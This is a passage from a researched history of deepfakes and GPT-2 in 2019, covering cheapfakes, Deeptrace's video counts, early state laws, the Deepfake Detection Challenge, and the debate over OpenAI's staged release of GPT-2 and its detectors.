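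Ajder and colleagues worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that had advised on both cases. The foreword to their report describes the cases as possibly the most powerful signs that deepfakes were already destabilising politics. The report's account of them supports a narrower claim, that talk of deepfakes had made two political crises harder to resolve.

In May 2019 a video spread in which Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, seemed to slur her words. Someone had slowed real footage to about three-quarters of its speed and adjusted the pitch of her voice, which took no machine learning. On one Facebook page the clip got more than 2.2 million views in 48 hours, and commenters called her drunk. Ajder and colleagues wrote that Trump's account had shared this clip, but he posted a different one, a selection of her verbal stumbles from Fox Business. YouTube removed the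 slowed video. Facebook kept it up, showed it to fewer people and attached links to fact-checks.

In June, the artists Bill Posters and Daniel Howe tested whether Facebook would treat its own chief executive the same way. They posted a video to Instagram, which Facebook owns, that seems to show Mark Zuckerberg boasting about his power over people's stolen data. They had made it with the Israeli company CannyAI, using machine learning to match his lips to an actor's voice. The artists presented it as part of a project on data collection and didn't claim that it was real. CBS News reported that the video drew millions of views. Facebook left it up, as it had the Pelosi video.

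### Cheapfakes, and what machine learning adds

The Pelosi clip seems to have misled more people than the Obama and Zuckerberg videos, and anyone with a basic video editor could have made it. In November 2018 the White House had used another simply edited video to try to justify taking away CNN reporter Jim Acosta's press pass. The video showed Acosta and an intern reaching for a microphone, with the speed altered so that his arm seemed to strike at hers. A judge soon ordered the White House to restore the pass.

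In *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 study for the research institute Data & Society, Paris and Donovan called such videos cheapfakes. The term covers misleading media made with ordinary means, such as slowing or cutting footage, hiring a lookalike or giving old footage a false caption. They placed cheapfakes and deepfakes on one spectrum and argued that deception had never required advanced technology. In their view, a recording doesn't prove anything by itself. Courts, journalists and experts have to establish where it came from and what it shows, and powerful people have always had more influence over the result.

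Paris and Donovan therefore distrusted a purely technical solution. If only a few specialists with detection software can authenticate a video, people without access to them are worse off. A woman whose former partner circulates a fake may not have an expert to call, as a senator would. The two researchers wanted the communities most at risk to help decide what counts as evidence.

Several propaganda researchers agreed that deepfakes were getting too much attention. In Axios' *Why the deepfakes threat is shallow* (2019), Darren Linvill of Clemson University predicted that they would be "less of a problem than funny memes". He said that the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind many fake American accounts, had barely used outright fake news after early 2015. Another researcher, François, described how someone might deny a chemical attack by posting a photograph of the same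 place taken before it happened. Software that looks for altered pixels cannot catch this, because the photograph is real and only the caption is false.

The main reasons given for worrying about deepfakes anyway are cost and scale. A cheapfake needs footage that already nearly shows what the forger wants. Slowing a speech can make Pelosi sound drunk, but it can't make her announce a war. A deepfake could show her doing that, and once the software exists, each further video costs less. Ajder and colleagues found a service selling custom videos from $2.99, though one such site needed 250 photographs of the target and two days of processing. Hwang, writing for a research centre at Georgetown University, agreed that crude deepfakes would become easier to make but thought detection could largely contain them. He expected the greater danger to come from skilled groups that tailor a fake to one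 occasion.

Paris and Donovan were right about the elections of those years. Deepfakes played little part even in the 2020 presidential race, and Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* cites an NPR report that attributed this to how well cheapfakes worked. Paris and Donovan's argument is much weaker for pornography, because slowing or relabelling a clip cannot put a woman's face on a moving body. Machine learning let ordinary people do that for the first time.

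### Deeptrace counts the videos

In the autumn of 2019, Deeptrace reported that its researchers had found 14,678 deepfake videos online from June to the end of July, up 84 percent from 7,964 the previous December. Nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography held 13,254 of them, and general pornography sites held another 802. Together these made up 96 percent of the total, leaving about 620 videos elsewhere. Four of the dedicated sites had recorded more than 134 million views.

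The researchers found the dedicated sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums. They searched the ten most popular pornography sites for the word "deepfake", and on YouTube they counted only videos from channels that specialised in deepfakes. They couldn't search private messages, so they would have missed a video that spread on WhatsApp, as the one of Rana Ayyub did. They would also have missed most fakes meant to deceive, because the makers wouldn't label them "deepfake". Two of the pornography sites may have included videos made without machine learning. The total is best read as a count of openly labelled deepfakes that someone searching in English could find.

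The description of the victims has a similar problem. On the five largest usable pornography sites, every person the researchers identified was a woman, and 99 percent worked in entertainment. A quarter were South Korean, mostly pop singers. But the researchers took professions and nationalities from Wikidata, a database that mainly covers people with some public profile. A student whose classmate had made a video of her would rarely be listed there, even if the video's title included her name, so the 99 percent figure is weak evidence of how often deepfakes targeted private women.

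Deeptrace sold detection and monitoring, as Fortune (2019) noted, so it had a commercial interest in a growing threat. In the foreword to its report, the company wrote that the belief in video as a reliable record was "no longer tenable". A few hundred openly labelled clips outside pornography hardly prove that. The finding on pornography is more credible because the margin is so wide. If the researchers had missed another 5,000 videos, none of them pornographic, pornography would still have made up more than 70 percent of the total. Henry Ajder, who led the research, told Tech Times (2019) that the debate was "all about the politics or fraud" and that many people forgot a harm women were already suffering.

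### The first laws

American states began to pass laws on deepfakes in 2019. Virginia's law covered sexual images, Texas's covered elections, and California passed a separate law on each. The House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on deepfakes that June, but Congress had passed no general ban by the end of the year.

| Law | Subject | What it covers | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia, from July 2019 | Sexual images | Maliciously sharing or selling nude images of a recognisable person, including fakes, to coerce, harass or intimidate | Up to a year in jail and a $2,500 fine |
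| Texas, from September 2019 | Elections | Making a deceptive video and having it published within 30 days of an election, to hurt a candidate or sway the result | Up to a year in jail and a $4,000 fine |
| California AB 602, from January 2020 | Sexual images | Sharing sexually explicit fakes of a person who did not consent | The person shown can sue for damages |
| California AB 730, from January 2020 | Elections | Knowingly or recklessly distributing deceptive audio, pictures or video of a candidate within 60 days of an election | The candidate can seek a court order or damages |

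Virginia amended its revenge pornography law to also protect people whose pictures were used to make fake images. The law covered images made by any method, including faces pasted on with Photoshop. But it required hostile intent, which left a large gap. A man who posted a clip of an actress for other fans could say he had not meant to harass anyone, as many members of r/deepfakes probably would have.

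California's AB 602 did not require an intent to harass, so it was better suited to cases against hobbyists. But a victim had to sue the maker herself, which meant identifying someone anonymous and paying a lawyer. Section 230 still protected most sites that hosted users' uploads.

California's AB 730 allowed manipulated political videos if they were clearly labelled, and it also exempted satire and news reports. Under the state's AB 602, which covered pornographic deepfakes, a disclaimer was no defence. The difference makes sense because a false campaign video does its damage by deceiving voters, which an honest label prevents, while a pornographic deepfake harms the woman in it even if every viewer knows that it is fake.

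The time limits in the electoral laws were a compromise with free speech, which the American constitution protects most strongly in politics. A short ban interferes with less satire and argument and covers the weeks when a candidate has least time to reply, but it leaves most of the year uncovered. The slowed video of Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, appeared more than nine months before her next election, so California's AB 730 would not have applied to it even if it had been in force. The Texas law covered only video, so it did not apply to faked recordings of a candidate's voice, which Chesney and Citron had named as a danger on the eve of an election.

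### The Deepfake Detection Challenge

Technology companies focused on detection. On 5 September 2019 Facebook, Microsoft, the Partnership on AI and several universities announced the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to write software that recognises face-swapped video. It ran from December 2019 to March 2020 and offered $1 million in prizes. Congress created its own $5 million prize in a defence bill, according to Federal Times' *Deepfake videos pose a threat, but ‘dumbfakes’ may be worse*.

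Deepfake detectors need many examples to learn from, but earlier collections were small and often used people's faces without consent. Facebook instead filmed 3,426 paid actors who had agreed to let software alter their faces (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020, *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset*). The collection used 960 of them and contained more than 100,000 fake clips. Most of the fakes were made with the same design as the first deepfakes, because most public deepfakes still relied on it.

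The contest drew 2,114 entrants, who could check their progress on a public set of 4,000 clips. The organisers then chose the winners using 10,000 clips that no entrant had seen. Half of these came from the internet, and many of the rest had blurring, added noise or moving text. Some actors wore the dog faces and flower crowns popular on social media. Of the added objects, the flower crown, which covers only part of the forehead, caused the detectors the most trouble.

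The best program on the public clips was right 82.56 percent of the time. Meta's *Deepfake Detection Challenge Results* (2020) reports that the winner, by Selim Seferbekov, was right on 65.18 percent of the unseen clips. Half of those clips were fake, so guessing would have scored about 50 percent. Rankings on the public clips were a poor guide to the final order. Seferbekov's program had ranked fourth on them, and the runner-up had ranked 37th.

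The organisers ranked the programs by log loss, which penalises confident mistakes. Lower scores are better. A program that gives every video a 50 percent chance of being fake scores 0.69, and about 40 percent of the entries did worse. The winner scored 0.20 on new clips made for the contest but 0.66 on clips from the internet, only slightly better than giving every video a 50 percent chance.

Even these scores overstate how well a detector would work on a social network, because hardly any of the videos there are fake. Dolhansky and colleagues suggest that the share may be below one in a million. If a detector caught 90 percent of fakes and wrongly flagged 1 percent of genuine videos, then among a million genuine videos and one fake, it would flag about 10,000 genuine videos and probably the fake as well.

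They proposed a correction to precision, the share of flagged videos that really are fake:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP is the number of fakes that the detector correctly flags, and FP is the number of genuine videos that it flags by mistake. The factor α is how many times rarer fakes are in real life than in the test. When Seferbekov's program was set to catch 90 percent of the fakes from the internet, about 54 percent of the clips it flagged were fake. With α at 100, that share falls to roughly 1 percent. A company could still use such a program to choose videos for people to check, but not to delete videos automatically.

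Mike Schroepfer, Facebook's chief technology officer, was pleased with the contest all the same. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Identifying 'deepfakes' remains major challenge in cyberspace*, he told reporters that deepfakes were "currently not a big issue" for the company and that he wanted the tools ready before deepfakes became one. Poor image quality was still a problem for detectors years later. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026) describes a contest devoted to it, on the grounds that a detector is "nearly worthless" in practice if slight damage to a picture can defeat it.

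## OpenAI withholds GPT-2, February 2019

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI introduced GPT-2, a program that could write a page of fluent English. OpenAI was at the time a nonprofit that normally shared its research, but it declined to publish the full version. Until then, most fears about synthetic media had concerned faces and voices, and OpenAI extended them to text.

### How GPT-2 writes

GPT-2 is a transformer language model. OpenAI trained it in four sizes, with 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. (OpenAI first gave slightly lower counts for the three smaller models and later corrected them.) The largest had more than ten times the parameters and training text of GPT, OpenAI's model from the previous year.

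The team wanted varied and readable text, but found that much of the text collected automatically from the web is unintelligible. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they relied on Reddit users' votes to select pages. They collected pages linked from Reddit posts with at least 3 karma, the site's points for approval by other users. This gave them 45 million links. After removing duplicates and all Wikipedia pages, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

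GPT-2 reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. During training, the software compared the model's prediction for each next token with the token that really followed, and adjusted the weights to make that token more probable. The probability of a whole text x, made of the tokens s₁ to sₙ, is the product of all these predictions:

p(x) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

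The upright bar means "given". In practice the model can take into account at most 1,024 tokens, which is several hundred words.

Suppose such a model has to continue the text "She took the cake out of the". It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In this invented example, "oven" gets 60 percent, "fridge" 20, "box" 10 and "pan" 5, which leaves 5 percent for the other 50,253 tokens together. If the software always chose the most likely token, it would produce the same text every time and tend to repeat itself. If it drew at random from the whole list according to these probabilities, it would pick one of those 50,253 tokens about once in twenty draws. The chance of avoiding them for 100 tokens in a row is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 percent, so nearly every paragraph would contain at least one. Many of these tokens would make no sense in context, and the model would have to continue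 the text from them.

Top-k sampling prevents this by keeping only the k most likely tokens. With k = 3, the software keeps "oven", "fridge" and "box", whose probabilities add up to 90 percent. It divides each probability by 0.9 so that they add up to 100 percent again, which gives 66.7, 22.2 and 11.1 percent. The software then draws a random number between 0 and 100. A number up to 66.7 gives "oven", one between 66.7 and 88.9 gives "fridge", and anything higher gives "box". If it draws 75, the sentence becomes "She took the cake out of the fridge", and the model calculates new probabilities for the next token.

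OpenAI used k = 40 for most of the samples in its paper. In one test, the model continued the same baking blog six times from the words "out of this". All six continuations begin with "recipe", which must have been by far the most likely token, but then they diverge. One lists the ingredients of meringue cookies, another describes two failures on Christmas morning, and a third moves from sugar to a card with kittens on it.

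Most of this text was new. Radford and colleagues found that in most samples, less than 1 percent of eight-word runs also occurred in the training text. The median for human-written pages was 2.6 percent. A spam filter that searches for copied passages would therefore catch little of GPT-2's output.

### Scores, samples and mistakes

OpenAI tested GPT-2 "zero-shot", meaning that the model had no training on the tests' own material. It set records on seven of eight collections of text used to test language models. Several of these tests measure perplexity, or how much the real text surprises the model. If a model gave the three words that really came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity is

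(1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(−1/3) = 64^(1/3) = 4.

On average, it was as uncertain as someone choosing evenly among four words. A lower number is better.

The largest gain was on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of passages where people need at least 50 tokens of context to guess it. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6, compared with a human level of about 1 to 2. It predicted the right word 53 percent of the time, while people do so more than 95 percent of the time. Its accuracy rose to 63 percent, four points above the previous record, only after the researchers added a filter to rule out common words that rarely end a sentence.

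The researchers were more interested in tasks that they hadn't trained the model to do. For example, a model has to translate a little to predict the word after "which translates as", and web pages contain many such phrases. When the researchers added "TL;DR:", short for "too long; didn't read", to the end of a news article, GPT-2 produced something like a summary. By the usual measure, though, its summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations into French were slightly worse than those made by replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent, and it answered 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly. Alec Radford, the lead author, tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. He and his colleagues wrote that this zero-shot performance was "still far from use-able" for practical purposes.

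Most people judged GPT-2 by its stories. In the best-known one, OpenAI supplied two sentences about scientists who find a herd of English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. The model continued with a Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz, who climbs a peak, sees the herd and is quoted on its origins. The researchers had picked this version from ten attempts. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that it had chosen its examples by hand, though it thought them fairly typical. It said that about half the samples were reasonable on topics common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, and warned of poor results on technical subjects. It also listed faults, including repetition, sudden changes of topic and descriptions of fires burning under water.

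Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher and an editor of the online magazine The Gradient, found more faults in the unicorn story. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he pointed out that the unicorns have one distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next. He also thought that the subject made the model look better, because nonsense is less noticeable in a story about talking unicorns. His criticism of the example is fair, but he had judged the unselected samples from the wrong page. After Radford told him, he added a correction that the raw samples were much closer to the selected ones.

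### What OpenAI held back, and its reasons

OpenAI published the 124M model, the research paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, the training code and the dataset. The paper described the network's design and how to collect the training text, so OpenAI was withholding the trained models more than the knowledge of how to build them.

OpenAI warned that people might use models like GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive or faked social media posts, spam and phishing. The company had already found that, after further training on Amazon reviews, GPT-2 could write a review for a chosen product category and star rating. OpenAI also listed likely benefits, such as writing assistants and better translation.

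It also argued that GPT-2, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, meant fake content was getting cheaper to produce. The public would have to become more sceptical of text online, it said, just as deepfakes called for more scepticism about images. In a footnote, it suggested that politicians consider penalties for misusing such systems, as some had proposed for deepfakes. IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed of a machine that can produce language* likewise traces the decision to concern about deepfakes in the preceding months.

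OpenAI had already written in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, that it expected "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Miles Brundage, the lead author of the 2018 report on malicious use, had since joined the company and helped write the announcement, as did Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who had also worked on that report. People outside OpenAI were discussing restraint too. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* (2018) had described a possible model from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's makers first and publish only after the makers have had time to fix it.

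OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped that fewer groups would be able to do so at first, which would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major research organisation was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before.

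### "Too dangerous to release"

In its announcement of GPT-2, OpenAI wrote of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It did not use the words "too dangerous to release", although people now remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI described that way.

The press began using the phrase "too dangerous to release" almost at once. On the day of the announcement, the Guardian used a version of it in a headline, softened by "may be". The next day, the Independent dropped that qualification in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (Cockburn, 2019). The article's first sentence attributes to the creators the claim that the software is too dangerous to make public, but its quotations from OpenAI are all milder and all come from the announcement. Also on 15 February, Nieman Lab put the words in quotation marks in the headline of *A new AI fake-news generator may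 be “too dangerous to release”* (2019), as if quoting someone. TechRadar used the headline *AI news writing system deemed too dangerous to release*, without attributing the judgment to anyone.

Other outlets were more careful. KSL's *This AI is so good at writing* quoted OpenAI's wording, and TechCentral.ie's *AI fake text generator hobbled over fear of ‘malicious applications’* used "hobbled", which fit because OpenAI had published a weaker version. But the stronger phrase, "too dangerous", lasted. By November, Sophos' *AI wordsmith too dangerous to be released has been released* (2019) reported as fact that GPT-2's creators had at first deemed it too dangerous.

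Headline writers correctly reported that OpenAI withheld the model because people might do harm with it, but they left out the company's uncertainty and the time limit. OpenAI had described the delay as an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months, which left it room to change its mind. Without such qualifications, a company that calls a program too dangerous and later publishes it looks either reckless or dishonest.

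### Would cheap fake text matter?

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, wrote the main defence of OpenAI's decision as a reply to Zhang. In *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019), published in The Gradient, he worried less about long false articles than about astroturfing, the practice of faking public support. His example was the fake comments urging the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecommunications regulator, to abolish its net neutrality rules. Their almost identical wording revealed that they were fake. Having people write varied comments would have been slow and expensive, but GPT-2 could produce endless variations, and a two-sentence comment is too short for the model to become incoherent.

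Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine-learning teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. He told The Verge, in a remark that Zelikman quotes, that the technology could fill Twitter, email and the web with plausible prose that would "drown out all other speech and be impossible to filter".

Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, doubted that lies were effective because of their quantity. The Berkman Klein Center's *Could ‘fake text’ be the next global political threat?* (2019) reports his view that political extremists and trolls write the most damaging false stories, usually about subjects that stir up deep hatred, such as immigration or election fraud. People already do this well and at little cost, so a machine that produces many dull falsehoods doesn't add much.

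Benkler's objection is strong for misleading news, the first misuse on OpenAI's list, because one story that catches on matters more than a thousand that don't. It is weaker for spam, fake reviews and astroturfing, which depend on volume. Even for these, the saving in 2019 was smaller than it seemed. In an invented example, a campaign wants a million comments, and a writer paid $12 an hour needs two minutes for each, so each comment costs 40 cents and the total is $400,000. If half of the model's drafts are usable and a checker takes 15 seconds to read one, each usable comment takes 30 seconds of work and costs 10 cents, or $100,000 in total. The campaign could get its text almost free only by posting every draft unread, including the unusable ones. These figures leave out the cost of the fake accounts, which is the same whether a person or the model writes the comments.

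### Openness as a defence

Zhang accepted that people might misuse GPT-2, but thought secrecy was the wrong response. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. Knowing about Photoshop makes people harder to fool, whereas knowing about the atom bomb doesn't protect anyone from fallout. Governments therefore have to restrict the materials and knowledge needed to build a bomb. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs partly because few people knew photographs could be altered. Zhang argued that thirty years of easy photo editing had done society little harm because everyone had learned to be suspicious of photographs, and that they would learn to be suspicious of text too.

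Zelikman replied that text is different. A photograph usually supports a claim made in words, so people can become warier of pictures and still rely on what others tell them. If they can no longer assume that the others in a discussion are human, they have little left to rely on. He considered the possible remedies and disliked them all. Websites could check every user's identity, but that would end anonymity. People could listen only to those they already trust, but then they would hear only their own side. A minimum length for comments would work only until the models improved.

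Zhang's comparison has the same weakness as the earlier claim that awareness would protect people from fake video, since readers who are generally suspicious can rarely tell which comment is false. It is also not obvious that raising awareness requires releasing the weights. Newspapers around the world covered OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 even though the company withheld the model. Zhang's answer was that people learn more from things they can use, and he mentioned a website that uses openly published code to show portraits of people who don't exist. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, likewise thought that a tool few people could try would remain "abstract and mysterious" to everyone else.

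The more immediate complaint from researchers was that outsiders could not fully verify OpenAI's scores without the large model. Zhang didn't doubt these scores, but he warned that other researchers would lie about theirs, and that nobody could catch them without a way to check. In AI, a trained model is both the result of an experiment and the best description of it. Shevlane explains in *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with AI researchers, that the field expects authors to publish their code and models so that others can check their claims and build on them. The same habit leads researchers to release systems that anyone can use as if they were only scientific findings.

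Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip maker Nvidia, argued that withholding the model hurt students and academics with the fewest resources, especially in marginalised communities, and did little to stop malicious people from reproducing it. She made the argument in a discussion reported in VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*.

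Amanda Askell and Brundage answered for OpenAI in the same discussion. They were not confident enough that people would put the model to more good uses than bad ones, and they were considering giving access to vetted researchers and companies. Zelikman also favoured lending the model to nonprofit institutions under contract. This would meet part of Anandkumar's objection, though a student without connections is unlikely to be chosen as a vetted partner. A Lawfare article later praised OpenAI for sharing with trusted partners, because closed publication otherwise favours large institutions over small ones.

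Zhang hoped that 2019 would not be the year when AI research went from open to closed. OpenAI, at least, did become more closed. More than five years later, Lambert wrote in *Some thoughts on OpenAI returning to open releases* that the company was preparing its first language model with public weights since GPT-2. By then, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on openness (quoted in Willison, 2025). The GPT-2 decision may have made secrecy easier to defend, but a company that sells access to its models also has a commercial reason to keep the weights private.

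The disagreement continued after GPT-2. In 2026 the academic Yoav Artzi described open models as a lifeline for university research (Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*), but accepted that there were valid security reasons to restrict them.

### Practice or publicity

Some researchers did not believe that OpenAI was really worried. François Chollet, the creator of the widely used programming library Keras, was among those who called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt, according to VentureBeat. The critics had some reason for suspicion, since GPT-2 was largely an enlarged version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier. The company also let a few journalists try the full version while most researchers could not, and its explanation of the release strategy in the announcement ended with a job advertisement.

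Howard thought these critics had missed the point. Academics valued new algorithms and saw none in the program, but every layperson he had spoken to was astonished by what it could do. He had warned about the misuse of language models for some time, and most people had ignored the danger until they saw a demonstration.

Zelikman valued the decision mainly as practice. GPT-2 could do limited harm, so researchers and lawmakers could use it to work out rules before somebody built a much more dangerous model. OpenAI made a similar case, hoping that its experiment would give the field something concrete to discuss. Zelikman thought the publicity helped, since laws rarely change without it.

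Withholding GPT-2 could have been both a bid for publicity and useful practice. OpenAI wanted a public debate about publishing dangerous research, and it couldn't have had one without attention. It also listed many of the model's failings in its announcement, which makes it less likely that the announcement was only advertising. But if people conclude that OpenAI raised a false alarm over GPT-2, they may pay less attention when it warns of a more capable model.

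### A few months' head start

OpenAI's case depended on how long it would take others to build the same thing. The day after the announcement, Howard estimated the cost of doing so. Training the original GPT had taken eight graphics processors a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need eighty. A rented server with eight processors cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten would cost a little over $50,000. He doubled this to allow for failed attempts, to get roughly $100,000. Someone willing to wait ten months could buy the equipment for about $20,000.

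He concluded that another organisation would need at least a couple of months to catch up, and he thought the delay was worth having. In computer security, a "zero-day" is a flaw that attackers can use before anyone has had time to prepare for it, and he didn't want AI researchers to treat such surprises as normal. However, $100,000 is very little for a government that wants to influence a foreign election, but a lot for a small group that wants to study the model or build defences. Withholding GPT-2 would therefore be most effective against the people Howard worried about least. Zelikman admitted the same problem and expected a copy to appear online within months.

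The comparison with computer security has another problem. When a researcher reports a flaw in a web browser, its makers can write a patch and send it to every user, but no such patch exists for people reading misleading text on an online forum. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which took up this debate, concluded that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security. This weakens the case for immediate publication, because defenders may be able to do little with what they learn. It also weakens the case for a short delay, unless somebody has a plan for using the time.

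Security researchers had not settled on keeping their work secret. One group had contributed to the 2018 report on malicious use and had often published models and code that could be misused. It defended publishing them in Elastic's *Why we release our security research*. The group wanted a careful discussion of the likely effects before each release, rather than a general rule for or against publishing.

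The two opposing essays in The Gradient came closest to agreeing on timing. Zhang allowed that a short delay might make sense for an especially dangerous deceptive technology, and asked OpenAI to commit to a release date if it believed GPT-2 was one. Zelikman wrote that he would probably support a fixed delay if he knew how long lawmakers and researchers needed to respond, but he didn't think anyone knew. Howard ended his own essay by asking whether OpenAI should release the model, and answered that he did not know, because publication would bring the misuse sooner but secrecy would leave people with fewer defences against it.

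## Nine months of staged release and what the tests found

When OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model in February 2019, it promised only to discuss the decision again in six months. By May it had adopted a plan, which it called staged release, to publish the four models from smallest to largest and study the risks between releases.

| Date in 2019 | Model | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|
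| 14 February | 124M | The research paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355M | Sample texts from the larger models and a simple detector |
| August | 774M | A first report on the release and a template agreement for lending models |
| 5 November | 1.5B | An updated report and a stronger detector |

Posts from the first months use OpenAI's uncorrected counts for the three smaller models: 117M, 345M and 762M.

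*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains OpenAI's reasoning for the staged release. Larger models write coherent text more reliably, which makes them more useful to everyone, including scammers, and experience with a smaller model gives some warning about the next one. This works if the danger grows gradually with size. If the 1.5B model could do something that the 774M model could not do at all, observing the 774M model would not reveal it. OpenAI partly covered this gap by giving outside researchers access to the unreleased model.

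### Partners and attackers

In August OpenAI named four partners that were studying the 774M model and the full one. Cornell University was studying whether readers fall for machine-written disinformation, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was building tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was checking whether detectors still work after someone has trained GPT-2 further on a particular subject.

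Under the agreement, partners could use the model only for approved, non-commercial research and could not pass it on. They had to show OpenAI their manuscripts before submitting them, so that OpenAI could check for safety problems, but the partners decided whether to publish.

These terms protected the weights reasonably well, but they let the developer choose who tested its model. A laboratory that wants early access to the next model has a reason to go easy on this one. There is no sign that the four universities softened their findings, and Middlebury's were unflattering, but the problem would matter more with a more dangerous model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), by Stanford researchers, later suggested that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, so that auditors would not fear losing it if they published unwelcome results.

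Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible attackers into three tiers by skill and resources. People in the lowest tier have little of either and act out of ideology or curiosity. Those in the middle tier can program moderately well and might build a product, such as a tool for web spam. The top tier is "advanced persistent threats", a security term for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, such as those working for a state.

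Howard had estimated that a copy would cost about $100,000, which would not stop the top tier. People in the lowest tier might be unable to run even a published model. The delay therefore mattered most for the middle tier, who could turn a published model into a spam tool but probably would not pay to train one.

### Did readers believe the text?

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell tested whether people found GPT-2's news articles credible. In one group of readers, 72 percent did, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles.

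A person generated the GPT-2 samples and picked some of them to show to readers, so the 72 percent describes a person working with GPT-2, not GPT-2 alone. This was a sensible design, because the researchers wanted to imitate a real disinformation operation, whose staff would be unlikely to post the failures. The person's time also adds to the cost of such an operation. About one reader in six did not find the genuine Times articles credible either, so some of the doubt about GPT-2's articles was probably doubt about news in general.

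Cornell researchers later compared three of the models, with about 200 respondents for each. OpenAI reported average credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355M model, 6.72 for the 774M model and 6.91 for the 1.5B model. Each model has roughly twice as many parameters as the one before, but the first doubling added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI cited the small second increase as a reason to publish the full model.

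This is a fair argument for the final step. If readers find the 774M model's text almost as credible, and anyone can already download that model, withholding the larger one does little to protect them. But a developer who compares each model only with the one before it could justify a long series of small steps, even if the last model were far more dangerous than the first. OpenAI also published these scores in November, after it had already released the 774M model, the step with the larger increase. In the August post announcing that release, OpenAI wrote that the early Cornell result and a similar one from another laboratory made it "generally more cautious about releasing language models".

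A credibility score also provides little information about spam and fake reviews, where volume matters more than credibility, or about whether propaganda changes what people think or do.

### Propaganda for four ideologies

The Middlebury researchers showed that fine-tuning GPT-2 could make it generate propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of texts until it writes in their style, and anyone who has the model's weights can do it.

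This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not that the group would gain much from it. A jihadist tract written by a computer may not recruit anyone, and extremists have always had plenty of tracts. The advantage would more likely come from volume, for example if one person used a fine-tuned model to fill a forum with fake supporters.

Detection software did badly on the models' output, but the researchers thought it could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was using a generator. This is presumably because the expert can run many posts from the same account through the software, and a weak signal is more convincing when it recurs.

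### Why 95 percent was not enough

OpenAI built its own detector by training RoBERTa, a language model from Facebook, to distinguish GPT-2's output from the web pages in GPT-2's training set. The detector caught about 95 percent of text from the 1.5B model. In August, however, OpenAI had estimated that a detector would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 percent accuracy in real use.

The reason is that most of what a detector examines is genuine, which also made the deepfake detectors of the time unfit to delete videos automatically. Suppose a website has 1,000,000 posts and a program wrote 1 percent of them, or 10,000. A detector that is right 95 percent of the time on both kinds flags 9,500 of the synthetic posts, but also 5 percent of the 990,000 human posts, or 49,500. Only about 16 percent of the 59,000 flagged posts are synthetic.

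If 1 percent of a million posts were synthetic, a detector with 99.9 percent accuracy would flag 9,990 synthetic posts and 990 human ones, so about 91 percent of the flagged posts would be synthetic. At 99.99 percent accuracy, it would flag 9,999 synthetic posts and 99 human ones, raising that share to 99 percent. These shares would be lower if synthetic posts were rarer.

An attacker could also make detection harder by fine-tuning the model or changing how it picks each word. OpenAI found that accuracy depended heavily on whether the detector had trained on text produced with the same sampling method as the text it was checking. Training on a mixture of methods helped, and so did training on output from the larger models, which was the hardest to recognise. OpenAI published the detector with the full model so that other researchers could improve on it, but admitted that attackers could use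 it to evade detection. It wanted websites to combine such software with human judgment and information beyond a post's wording, such as the age of the account.

### Grover, a generator built for defence

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence took a different view of publication. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) built a fake-news generator called Grover to learn how to detect such generators. Its design and three sizes matched GPT-2's, but they trained it only on news, using 120 gigabytes from about 5,000 sites.

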